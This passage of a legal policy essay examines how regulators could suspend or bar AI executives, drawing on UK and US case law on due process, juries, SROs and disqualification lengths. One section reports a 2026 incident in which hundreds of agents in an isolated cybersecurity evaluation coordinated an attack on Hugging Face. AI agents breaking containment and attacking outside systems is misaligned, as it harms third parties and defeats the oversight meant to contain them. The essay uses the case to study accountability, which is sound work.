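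Parliament originally went further, in a 2013 law that would have presumed the responsible manager was at fault unless she proved that she had taken reasonable steps. After objections from the industry, Parliament replaced that rule in 2016 and put the burden of proof back on the regulator. The presumption would have done much to solve the problem of missing records, since the manager usually controls them. But it could have ended the career of someone whose employer had lost or deleted the evidence in her favour.

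A failure at TSB, a British bank, shows how the idea of reasonable steps can apply to technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It said he had relied on the main supplier's assurances without making sure that TSB properly tested whether the supplier was ready. It did not accuse him of writing faulty software or of knowing that the system would fail. An AI executive who accepts a contractor's word that a testing environment is isolated could face the same criticism.

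The regime also has drawbacks. Ambitious managers may spend more time collecting evidence that they acted reasonably than doing so. A statement of responsibilities can also be wrong about who holds power if a chief executive routinely overrules the person named in it. Investigators would still need emails and testimony to find out whether that happened.

### The 2026 reforms and AI

In July 2025 the British government and the two financial regulators proposed to reduce the regime's burden, which the government aimed to halve overall. The regulators were due to settle the first changes in 2026. One proposal would give firms more time to find a permanent replacement when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. The government also wanted to reduce the number of roles that need advance approval, and to take the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could write a lighter version.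 It did not propose to abolish the duty to take reasonable steps.

These changes would matter differently for AI. A regulator has less need to approve every senior manager in advance if it can still identify the person in charge afterwards. But the certification rules cover people below senior management, who at an AI company may include the engineers who set up a dangerous test.

British regulators have also asked whether firms should have a senior manager specifically responsible for AI. Most of the firms and other groups that replied in 2023 thought the existing structure was adequate, though some wanted guidance on what reasonable steps would mean for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including an explanation of who is accountable when AI causes harm.

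The disagreement is mainly about how much a manager can be expected to foresee. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) does something that nobody predicted, its manager can argue that no reasonable step would have prevented it. That defence is fair for a truly new kind of failure. But a manager can often limit what an agent is able to do without predicting what it will try, by restricting its access to the internet, having someone watch it during the test, and making sure that person can stop it.

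Supporters of detailed guidance say that managers deserve to know the required precautions before they risk their careers. Opponents say that a checklist for AI may be out of date within months, and a manager who had followed it could then claim to have done enough. A regulator could get most of the benefit of both approaches by setting a few minimum precautions and judging everything else by what competent people knew at the time. The standard of reasonable care would then become stricter after each publicised accident.

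### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face would test any of these rules. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

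This account makes some human decisions clear. OpenAI chose to evaluate its agents' hacking ability. After finding the connection to Hugging Face, it moved to contain the agents, and it later paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI and METR both published their findings. These facts describe the company's response better than they identify who made which choice before July 11, and they do not show that any individual did anything wrong.

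The agents left a very large record, including more than 70,000 messages and files that METR says they exchanged. Investigators can use that record to work out what the agents did, and perhaps why. It is much less useful for deciding whether a person took reasonable steps, because the important human choices came before the agents began work. A regulator would need other evidence:

- **Approval.** Who authorised the evaluation, and what had that person read about its risks?
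- **Isolation.** Who was responsible for keeping the agents contained, what checks did they make, and did anyone accept a known weakness?
- **Monitoring.** Who was supposed to watch the agents, what alerts did they receive between July 11 and July 20, and did they have the authority to stop the test?
- **Earlier warnings.** Had similar agents behaved this way before, and which managers heard about it?
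- **Resources.** Did anyone ask for more time, staff or computing power to make the test safer, and who answered?

The answers could show that different people were at fault, or that nobody was. An engineer might have made an honest mistake that a good second check would have caught, in which case the regulator would look at whoever decided how to check the engineer's work. A manager might have asked for better isolation and been refused. Or everyone might have taken precautions that looked sensible at the time, and the incident revealed a danger that competent people had not anticipated. In that case the regulator should bar nobody, though it could require every developer to take stronger precautions before the next test.

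To tell these cases apart, the regulator would want to see the approval records and messages from before July 11, and to interview the people involved separately. It would also need a dated list of who was responsible for what. If OpenAI had such a list before the evaluation, investigators could start with the named people and ask what each did. A list written afterwards would be weaker evidence, because its writers would already know which job had gone wrong.

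## Emergency suspension, the hearing and who decides

Suppose an engineer tells the regulator on a Monday that the head of releases approved the last launch without reading its safety evaluation. The head of releases is due to approve another launch on Thursday. Three days is too short to examine the file logs, interview her colleagues and hold a hearing, so the regulator has to decide whether to impose an interim suspension (temporary removal from a role before the case is decided). A dangerous model may be released if the regulator waits, but if it suspends her and the engineer was wrong, it will have damaged her career on one person's word.

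### Suspension before a hearing

In the United States, the amount of procedure the government owes someone depends on a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that officials should have held a hearing first. The justices weighed three factors:

- how much the decision matters to the person it affects
- how likely a mistake is under the existing procedure, and how far extra steps would reduce that risk
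- what the government would lose by taking those steps, including money and time

Eldridge lost, partly because officials decided most disability cases on doctors' written reports, and partly because he would receive the missed payments if he won later. An executive's losses are harder to repair, because a regulator could make her employer restore her salary but could not erase the news stories about her suspension.

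Courts do not put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a mistaken suspension would do the head of releases 30 units of harm, and taking two days to hear her side would cut the chance of a mistake from 20 to 10 per cent. The delay would reduce her expected harm by 3 units (10 per cent of 30). If leaving her in post for those two days adds 1 unit of expected harm to the public, the regulator should wait. If she might approve a dangerous launch and the expected harm is 10 units, it should suspend her first and hear her afterwards.

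When someone is suspended before a hearing, the hearing must follow soon. In June 1976, New York's racing board suspended the horse trainer John Barchi for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug, although two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he knew nothing about it. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could suspend him before a full hearing. The drug test was good reason to suspect him, because New York's rules presumed that a trainer whose horse was drugged had at least been careless. But the state had set no deadline for the hearing and gave the board another 30 days to decide afterwards. The Court ruled this unconstitutional because Barchi could easily have served the whole suspension before anyone had to prove the case against him.

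In AI too, a short suspension can do all its damage before the hearing. If a regulator suspends a safety officer during the week of a launch she opposes, a hearing a month later might clear her, but the model would already be public.

An Iowa bank president named Mallen challenged a longer wait than Barchi's and lost. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the FDIC, and the next month the FDIC suspended him without first holding a hearing. By law, it had up to 30 days to hold one after he asked, and 60 more to decide. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously accepted this timetable in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). It reasoned that the suspension was unlikely to be baseless, because an independent grand jury had found probable cause, and that the indictment had already done most of the damage to his reputation. The justices added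 that a rushed decision might hurt him, because an agency in doubt could leave the suspension in place.

The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1997 when it let a state suspend a public employee without pay or a prior hearing after police had arrested and charged him.

An AI regulator will seldom have an indictment to rely on. The engineer's report is an accusation, and nobody independent has examined it. American banking law has another procedure that would fit better. A regulator that has begun a case to remove a banker can suspend him immediately, without any criminal charge, if this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The banker then has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. A judge's early look at the evidence could do some of the work that the grand jury did in Mallen's case. (New York's bill A3356 also has a clause on summary suspension.)

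### Care workers and doctors in Britain

A British scheme for care workers went wrong because workers could be suspended easily but had to wait a long time for a hearing. Employers had to report any worker they dismissed for misconduct that put a vulnerable adult at risk. Officials could then provisionally add the worker to a list of unsuitable people before asking for her side, and no care home could employ her while she was on it.

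A nurse, Ms Quinn, resigned in June 2005 while her employer was investigating claims that she had given two residents the wrong medication. She found a new job caring for disabled adults. More than five months after she was reported, officials provisionally listed her and she had to leave that job. She sent them a complete answer to the allegations. Almost eight months later, they told her they would not confirm the listing.

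The House of Lords unanimously held in *R (Wright) v Secretary of State for Health* (2009) that the scheme was incompatible with the rights to a fair hearing and to private life. The right to a fair hearing does not usually apply to interim orders. Baroness Hale explained that it applied here because an employer who has replaced a care worker is unlikely to take her back, whereas a court that freezes someone's money can later release it. An AI regulator could make its interim orders easier to reverse by barring the head of releases only from approving launches and requiring her company to keep her job open on full pay.

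The scheme's figures suggest that many provisional listings were unnecessary. Officials provisionally listed about 45 per cent of the workers reported to them, but only about 20 per cent of reports ended in a confirmed listing. If both figures describe the same cases, at least 25 of every 45 people provisionally listed later came off the list. They had all lost months of work by then, although some may have done what their employers alleged.

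The Court of Appeal had tried to save the scheme by requiring officials to hear the worker first unless the delay would put someone at risk. Officials used that exception in 21 cases, but in most of them they took three to six months to list the worker, which was enough time to ask the worker what happened.

The legal blog Head of Legal argued that the structure of the law did not cause these delays. This is partly right, since diligent officials could have finished most cases in weeks. But the law did not require them to hurry, and a worker had to spend nine months on the list before she could ask a tribunal to take over her case.

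British doctors can face much longer interim suspensions, but they are better protected. Under the Medical Act 1983, a tribunal can suspend a doctor or restrict her practice for up to 18 months while investigators work. It must review the order at least every six months. A court must approve any extension, which can last up to 12 months at a time. The doctor can attend a hearing with a lawyer before the tribunal makes the order, but the tribunal does not decide whether the allegations are true.

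Even a fairly quick appeal can come too late. *Policing Care in the House of Lords* calls the law that let a health authority ask a magistrate to cancel a care home's registration without telling the owners "a legal ambush". The Jains, who owned a nursing home in Nottingham, won their appeal about four months after a magistrate closed it, but by then their business had collapsed. The House of Lords later held that the authority owed them no duty of care. An AI law could provide compensation for people whom a regulator suspends without good reason, which would also make officials think harder before they act.

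### What a fair hearing contains

If the regulator suspends the head of releases, it must soon justify the suspension and later prove its case for a lasting bar. The early hearing can be fairly simple. In *Mallen*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that a suspended banker needed notice, a lawyer, and the chance to make written submissions and oral argument. The Court did not think he had an absolute right to call live witnesses.

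The hearing on a lasting bar needs more safeguards than an emergency suspension, because it will settle disputed facts. The notice should state which launch the head of releases approved, which evaluation she allegedly skipped and which duty this breached, because a charge of "poor safety judgement" would be too vague for her to answer.

She also needs the evidence, including the parts that help her. The company probably cut off her access to its systems when it suspended her, so she cannot look up the file logs or show that the logging system failed that week. The regulator should order the company to preserve the logs on the first day and give her lawyer a copy. She may struggle to pay the lawyer, especially if her employer wants her to take the blame.

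Whether she needs to question the engineer who reported her depends on how much the case relies on him. If the logs prove that nobody opened the evaluation, the regulator may be able to keep his name secret to protect him from retaliation. If the case depends on his memory of something she said in a corridor, her lawyer must be able to ask how well he heard it and whether he wanted her job.

The people who decide the case should not have investigated it, and they should give written reasons, including which evidence they believed. Without those reasons, a judge on appeal would struggle to tell whether they had relied on the logs or on a rumour.

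### Secret evidence

Some evidence in AI cases will be too dangerous to publish. An evaluation might contain instructions for making a weapon, or an intelligence agency might have learned from a spy that someone plans to sell model weights.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Navy told Thomas Egan, the labourer at a submarine base, about its concerns, including convictions he had failed to disclose, and let him reply. The case matters for secret evidence because people outside the Navy could check so little. The appeals board could review only whether the Navy had really denied him a clearance, whether his job required one and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps.

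The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the employee in an earlier case, *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a defence contractor, had lost his clearance and his job in 1953, largely because of statements by informants he could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised such a procedure. Congress could authorise one for AI, but it would have to do so explicitly, and people barred under it could still argue that it was unconstitutional.

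British courts sometimes use a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person but cannot discuss it with him. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed this procedure in a discrimination claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives. It held that he had no automatic right to even a summary of the secret allegations. A special advocate can show that a source is weak, but cannot ask the client whether he was in the country on the day of a meeting alleged in the secret evidence.

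The fairest approach would be to use secret evidence only to decide who has access to model weights or classified work. If the regulator wants to bar someone from leading AI development generally, it should prove its case with evidence she can answer, or at least with a summary detailed enough for her to answer. Commercial secrets are easier to handle because her lawyer and a technical expert can promise to keep the company's documents confidential, and the tribunal can hear that part of the case in private.

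### Four possible deciders

Legislators could give the final decision to a court, a government agency, a professional tribunal or a self-regulatory organization (SRO), the kind of industry body that AI companies have proposed.

| Decider | Existing example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | British judges disqualify company directors | The judge does not work for the regulator | Cases are slow, and the judge may know little about AI |
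| Agency | American banking regulators remove bankers | Staff know the industry and can act quickly | One organisation both accuses and decides |
| Professional tribunal | A tribunal separate from the investigators hears cases against British doctors | It can combine expertise with independence | Frontier AI has no single profession with a register and agreed standards |
| SRO | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) disciplines American stockbrokers | It knows current practice, and the industry pays for it | Colleagues and competitors may sit in judgement |

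Conflicts of interest on hearing panels would be a worse problem for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) in AI than in finance. FINRA can draw its panels from thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A panel member from one of them might want to remove a talented competitor, or might be lenient with her because he expects to face a panel himself.

A court seems the best choice for imposing long bars, with an agency bringing the case and expert assessors helping the judge. A full trial would be too slow for a two-week suspension, so the agency could act first and then go to a judge.

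### Juries after *Jarkesy*

The Constitution also limits what an American agency can decide for itself. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, of misleading investors. Its own officials heard the case, fined him and his firm $300,000 and barred him from parts of the securities industry. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Jarkesy had a right to a jury, so the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own hearings. The Court reasoned that the claim resembled a traditional fraud suit and that awarding money to punish or deter had historically required a jury.

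A right to a civil jury does not turn a penalty into a criminal punishment under *Hudson*. The jury would still decide on the balance of probabilities.

An AI regulator would probably need a jury to fine an executive who lied about a safety test, because that resembles fraud. A fine for skipping a required evaluation is more likely to be allowed without a jury. In 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency impose penalties without a jury under new workplace safety rules, though the majority in *Jarkesy* read that decision narrowly.

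The Court did not decide whether a bar alone requires a jury. The argument that it does not is fairly strong, because a bar works like an injunction (a court order to do or avoid something), and judges have long issued those without juries. The opposing argument is that bars punish people. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, took that view in the 2017 case of John Saad, a broker whom FINRA had barred for falsifying expenses. He wrote that expelling a broker was punitive because it did nothing to repay the victims. His court upheld the bar three years later.

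Courts have mostly decided cases since *Jarkesy* on procedural grounds. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Reinstate Post-Jarkesy Suit* (2026), a press release from lawyers opposing the SEC, describes Michael and David Sztrom's challenge to a "follow-on" proceeding, which the SEC uses to decide whether to bar someone after a court case. A district judge dismissed the challenge, and the Sztroms appealed. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026), another judge told a broker to take his objections to an appeals court that already had his case.

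Until the courts settle the question, a regulator could keep money penalties out of its own hearings and ask only for the bar.

### Bars imposed by a private body

FINRA is a private company, but almost every American brokerage has to belong to it. Its staff investigate and bring charges, and a hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry decide the case. The accused can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. Courts generally treat FINRA as private, so someone under investigation usually cannot claim the constitutional protection against self-incrimination when it questions her, and FINRA can bar her if she stays silent.

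In 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage it accused of ignoring an earlier order. Alpine sued, arguing that Congress cannot give government power to a private organisation without keeping control of it. A Harvard Law Review comment on an early order in the dispute, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), said this rule had seemed dead to scholars and courts.

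In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., partly sided with Alpine, barring FINRA from putting any expulsion of the firm into effect until the SEC had reviewed it, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Expulsion would have forced Alpine to close its securities-trading business, and the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that a later SEC decision could not have reversed that damage. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only Alpine, so it did not decide that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional.

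The reasoning might also apply to individuals, though somewhat less strongly. A barred broker can return if the SEC clears her, but she may have lost her clients by then. Under FINRA's rules at the time of the decision, most sanctions were paused while the SEC considered an appeal, but bars stayed in force unless the SEC paused them. *Between Contract and Command*, a law review article, argues that the SEC or a court should re-examine FINRA's most severe penalties from scratch.

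Critics want the courts to go much further. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, filed a brief in July supporting William Kielczewski's challenge to an SEC order in a case involving FINRA. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, the foundation's lawyer Zac Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA's officials exercise government power without being appointed as the Constitution requires. He concludes that a similar regulator for AI, which some industry and political leaders support, would also be unconstitutional.

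Morgan may turn out to be right, but he states a contested argument as if it were settled law. The *Alpine* court did not decide the appointments question, though Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, was more sympathetic to Morgan's side. FINRA told the Supreme Court in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) that it was continuing a "centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". Frontier AI has no such tradition, so that defence would be weaker for a new AI body.

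Government supervision would reduce the constitutional risk, but Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, points out that every added approval and appeal makes a private regulator slower and more like an ordinary agency. He would leave testing and technical standards to private bodies and let them recommend corrections. A federal agency would make any decision to exclude a company, or promptly review it before it took effect. The same division would suit individuals. An AI SRO could investigate the head of releases and recommend a bar, but a public official or judge would impose it.

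### Presidential control and political misuse

Giving the decision to a federal agency creates a different danger, because the president may control the agency. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, his letter said instead that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

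The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions that exercise executive power from being fired without cause. Executive power includes judging cases against private people, so a commission that barred AI executives would almost certainly be exercising it. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, because of its distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that Trump had failed to let a governor argue her case before he fired her.

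Defenders of presidential control say that voters can hold a president responsible for a bad regulator, whereas independent commissioners answer to nobody. That accountability is an advantage if the regulator is ignoring dangerous AI companies. But a chief executive who has publicly criticised the president, and whose main competitor is the president's friend, has much less reason to welcome presidential control.

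Governments have removed critics from sensitive work before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He had opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and the board that heard his case treated his attitude to that project as a reason to doubt him. His lawyers could not see some of the classified documents used against him. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

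In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke the security clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. He left within days. An AI company that depends on government contracts could face the same pressure to remove an executive.

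These cases also suggest a limit to the worry. Presidents can already use clearances and government contracts, among other tools, against an executive they dislike, and many of these tools involve less procedure than a bar would. A bar would be a rather inconvenient way to punish a critic if the government had to prove specific misconduct to a judge in public. It would be much easier to use for that purpose if officials whom the president can fire applied a vague fitness test, particularly if an interim suspension could last for months.

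The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority to approve a decision. Commissions usually have members from both parties, so a supermajority would need some support from the president's opponents. But after *Slaughter* the president might fire those opponents. Suppose he removes the two opposition members of a five-seat commission. If a decision needs four votes, the remaining three members cannot bar even someone dangerous, but if it needs two-thirds of the remaining members, they can bar anyone they choose. Requiring a judge to approve every bar avoids both problems, because the president cannot fire federal judges.

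A judge offers less protection against selective enforcement. If most release managers occasionally skip an evaluation, the regulator could bring an accurate case against one whose company annoyed the president and ignore the same conduct at a friendly company. American courts rarely order agencies to bring cases. A legislature could make favouritism easier to spot by requiring the regulator to publish every referral it receives, without the person's name, and its reasons for acting or closing the file.

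### The final appeal

An appeal is of limited use if the bar expires before the appeal is heard. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to D.C. Circuit* (2026), a press release supporting the brokerage Lek Securities, says the SEC took ten years to rule on Lek's appeal against sanctions the New York Stock Exchange imposed in 2015. If the head of releases were barred while she waited that long, most of the models she knew how to evaluate would be obsolete.

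She would also have to raise her objections early. Eric Smith, a consultant whom FINRA had disciplined, asked a federal appeals court to apply *Jarkesy* to his case. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra, Disciplined Consultant Quizzed on Jarkesy Case* (2025) reports that the judges asked why he had not raised *Jarkesy* before the SEC, which ruled on his case about two months after that decision. His lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance say in *NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA* (2026) that most of the judges thought the SEC had probably violated his right to a jury. The court gave him no relief, and he asked for a rehearing.

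Frazier recommends fixed deadlines for agency reviews and a designated federal court for appeals against exclusion. Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses a deadline. A dangerous executive could return to work because of a backlog if the bar lapsed automatically, but the agency would have little reason to hurry if it continued. Sending the case to the court would avoid both problems, and the judge could decide whether the executive should stay away from launches in the meantime.

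## How long a bar lasts, what it covers and how it ends

Suppose a judge finds that the head of releases approved a launch without reading its evaluation, and concludes that she is unfit to approve another. The judge still has to decide how long to bar her and from which jobs, and she will want to know how she can return.

### Choosing a length in Britain

British courts could disqualify unfit directors for two to 15 years, but judges at first used that range unevenly. In 1989 the High Court made 115 disqualification orders under section 6, only one of them for more than five years. County courts made 123, 18 of them for more than five years. In the Court of Appeal's *Re Sevenoaks Stationers (Retail) Ltd* (1990), Lord Justice Dillon found such figures "somewhat disturbing". The appellant was Michael Cruddas, the accountant whom the judges thought incompetent but not dishonest, and his seven-year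 ban was the High Court's only order that year for more than five years.

The judges divided the range into three brackets, which courts still use:

- Two to five years is for cases that are relatively not very serious. They cut Cruddas's ban to five years, although five of his companies had failed owing creditors more than £559,000.
- Six to ten years is for serious cases that do not deserve the top bracket. Sidney Griffiths, who treated the money of a packing company called Westmid as his own and kept it trading when he must have known it was insolvent, received nine years.
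- More than ten years is for particularly serious cases, which may include people whom a court has disqualified before. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v McTighe* (1997), the Court of Appeal gave one director twelve years and another eight.

A director can reach the middle bracket without being dishonest. Nduka Obaigbena was disqualified for seven years in such a case, and his appeal failed. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the appeal court thought seven years was at the upper limit of what was reasonable on the facts. A British judge would probably put the head of releases in the lowest bracket if she had signed off one launch without reading its evaluation, and in the middle bracket if she had done so for six.

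The two-year minimum could cause problems in AI cases. A judge who thought six months was enough would have to either impose a two-year ban or find the person fit after all. Section 8 of the same Act has no minimum and does not require the company to be insolvent, yet judges still use the three brackets, according to The National Archives' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Amiss & Ors*. An AI statute could also omit the minimum and let judges use brackets.

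### Protection or sentencing

Griffiths's two fellow directors, Roy Conway and John Wassell, had sat on Westmid's board for 13 years without studying its annual accounts. They trusted him and did not notice what he was doing with the money. Each received the minimum ban of two years, and the government appealed for longer ones. In *Secretary Of State For Trade & Industry v Griffiths & Ors* (1997), the Court of Appeal said it would have chosen a somewhat longer period but upheld the decision because the trial judge had made no error of principle.

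The judges said that choosing the length of a disqualification is "little different from any sentencing exercise", although courts had often said that disqualification protects the public and is not a punishment. The judge starts with how serious the conduct was, then makes allowance for matters such as an admission, the director's age and health, and her behaviour before and since. The period must also deter other directors.

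A purely protective bar would have a different length. In an invented example, barring the head of releases at first prevents 8 units of harm a year, and does 2 units of harm a year to her and her employer. Her risk of repeating the mistake halves every two years, so after four years the bar prevents only 2 units a year and should end. If her company's models were eight times as dangerous, the bar would at first prevent 64 units a year and should last ten years. The eightfold increase in danger adds only six years because the risk fades, and if it never faded, the bar would have no end date.

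The average British ban rose from 5.8 years in 2021/22 to 8.1 years in 2025/26, according to the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates failed companies. In the later year, 773 of the 1,153 disqualifications involved alleged abuse of COVID-19 support schemes, and these averaged 9.4 years (Insolvency Service, 2026). The other 380 must have averaged about 5.5 years, so the increase does not mean that courts have become stricter.

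### American factors and permanent bars

American securities law has no equivalent of the British brackets. In 1979 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reviewed the SEC's permanent bar on Steadman, the mutual fund manager. The judges told the SEC, in an opinion that Justia reproduces, to consider at least six factors that courts already used when deciding whether to grant an injunction:

- how serious the conduct was
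- whether it happened once or repeatedly
- how far the person meant to deceive
- how sincerely she promises not to do it again
- whether she accepts that she was wrong
- how likely her job is to give her another opportunity

The first few factors favor the head of releases if she made one honest mistake, but the last counts against her because her job is to approve launches. The fifth factor can be unfair to someone who did read the evaluation. She cannot express remorse for skipping it, and a regulator that wrongly disbelieves her will treat her denial as another reason to bar her.

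The Fifth Circuit said that barring an investment adviser for isolated negligence would be a gross abuse of the SEC's discretion. It also required "compelling reasons" for a permanent bar, such as the person being unable ever to work within the law, or misconduct so bad that only permanent exclusion would deter others.

Good arguments support permanent bars in a small number of AI cases. If an engineer sells model weights to a criminal group, the damage may be irreversible, and the risk that she will do it again may not fall much over time. An indefinite bar also makes her prove she has changed, which is sensible when she knows far more about her own conduct than the regulator does.

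A permanent bar leaves any mistake by the regulator in place, and witnesses and records become harder to find as the years pass. It also gives the barred person less reason to reform, and an accused person more reason to fight the case than to admit what happened. The Fifth Circuit noted that "permanent" means "indefinite" because the SEC can modify its orders, but it did not think this made the sanction less severe. An indefinite bar is easier to defend if the statute specifies when the barred person may apply to end it and what they must show.

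### What a bar covers

A bar can cover one company, one office, a whole industry or a single activity. A British disqualification order bars a person from managing any company, "directly or indirectly", unless a court gives permission. Steadman's bar covered an industry and affected his property as well as his job. His lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the SEC had given Steadman 90 days to sell his firm's assets.

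Elon Musk's 2018 settlement barred him only from chairing Tesla, for three years. According to SEC (2018), Tesla had to replace him with an independent chairman, appoint two new independent directors and set up a committee to oversee his communications with investors. Musk remained chief executive and the largest shareholder, with about 22 per cent of the shares.

The settlement made some sense as a response to Elon Musk's misleading posts. A chairman leads the board that supervises the chief executive, so giving the chairmanship to someone else removed a conflict of interest. The controls on Musk's posts dealt with the misconduct itself. But he still ran Tesla's daily business and had more votes than any other shareholder in electing directors.

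By April 2019 Musk and the SEC were back in court over his posts. Hull (2019) reports in *Tesla CEO and the SEC Settle Legal Battle* that they avoided a ruling on whether he was in contempt by agreeing on a list of topics he could not write about without advance approval. Losing the chairmanship had evidently not settled the dispute, which was about the controls on his communications. Nobody can know whether a wider bar would have worked better, and it might have cost Tesla's shareholders a great deal.

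An AI regulator might remove a chief executive for pressing staff to skip evaluations, but she could still choose her successor if she kept a controlling shareholding. To prevent that, the bar would have to limit her voting rights too, as Elizabeth Holmes's settlement with the SEC did.

In March 2026 the British government proposed restrictions on directors as an alternative to disqualifying them, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' briefing *UK Insolvency Service Launches Consultation on Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms* (2026). This would create a formal option between full disqualification and nothing. The government will respond to the consultation in spring 2027, according to the Insolvency Service's *Corporate civil enforcement reforms* page.

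### Settling by undertaking

Most director disqualifications in Britain happen without a trial because the director signs an undertaking, which has much the same effect as a court order. A director who expects to lose saves the cost of a trial and avoids a public judgment about her conduct. If the evidence is strong, she has little to gain from a trial, because a judge who finds her unfit must disqualify her for at least two years. The government also saves money, and the public gets protection sooner.

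By 1997, settlements were common enough for the Court of Appeal to discuss them in Griffiths's case. The court approved of shortening a bar in return for an admission that saves a long trial, provided the judge first works out how long a bar the conduct deserves. It gave little weight to admissions of facts that nobody could dispute.

When a director signs an undertaking, no tribunal tests the evidence. An innocent person may sign because she cannot afford a lawyer, and a guilty person with good lawyers may get a shorter ban than she deserves. Other developers also learn less. If the head of releases promises to stay away from launches for three years and the regulator publishes only that promise, they cannot tell whether she ignored the evaluation or never received it, and each failure would require different precautions.

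Requiring a judge's approval helps only a little, as Musk's second settlement with the SEC shows. The SEC had accused him of disclosing his purchases of Twitter shares 11 days late in 2022, and wanted him to repay the $150 million he had allegedly saved. The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures, $1.5 million fine imposed* reports that a trust in his name agreed to pay 1 per cent of that sum, without admitting wrongdoing. *U.S. Judge Allows SEC-Musk Deal Despite ‘Significant Misgivings’* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a judge approved the deal in July 2026 despite "significant misgivings". The judge could at least make those doubts public, whereas in Britain the government can accept a director's undertaking without asking a judge.

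Under the 2026 British proposals, a government minister would decide whether to disqualify a director, instead of the courts, and appeals would go to a tribunal, according to Kirkland & Ellis. A director who wanted a judge to examine the evidence would have to bring the case herself.

An AI regulator could publish an agreed statement of facts with each undertaking, which would preserve more information while keeping the speed of undertakings. British courts have long had a version of this, the Carecraft procedure, in which the two sides agree the facts and a judge decides on that basis. Companies could keep dangerous technical details out of the statement. An independent reviewer could check a sample of undertakings against the evidence to find out whether the regulator was pressing people to sign in weak cases.

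### Ways back

The simplest way for a bar to end is for it to expire on a set date. The person can plan around that date because nobody has to reassess her first, but she may return with the same habits that got her barred.

A British director can ask a court for permission to return sooner under section 17 of the Act. If the court agrees, it allows her to manage one or more named companies and can impose strict conditions. The government must attend the hearing and point out anything relevant. Conway and Wassell got permission on the same day as their bans. They had bought Westmid's business from the receivers in 1991 and had run it well since then, so the trial judge let them keep running it if they promised to supply copies of its accounts.

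Letting two men return to much the same business just after a court had found them unfit is more sensible than it looks, because their failing was that they had let Griffiths dominate them, and he was no longer there. They would have had to ask the court again for permission to run any other company. The Court of Appeal did insist that judges fix the length of the ban first and consider permission separately, so that the prospect of permission neither shortens nor lengthens the ban.

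The third route is proof of rehabilitation, which matters most for indefinite bars. Rehabilitation is hard to prove, because a person barred from approving launches cannot show that she now approves them carefully. The Fifth Circuit suggested in a footnote that the SEC might learn from how the legal profession disbars its members. An AI regulator could let a barred release manager write recommendations that someone else approves. Comparing her recommendations with the test results after a year would give much better evidence than a course certificate or a letter from a friend.

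### Choosing the scope of an AI bar

The table compares four bars that an AI regulator might impose.

| Bar on | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding office as an executive or director | Setting budgets, deadlines and safety policy | Research, engineering and influence through shares | A chief executive who ignored her safety team |
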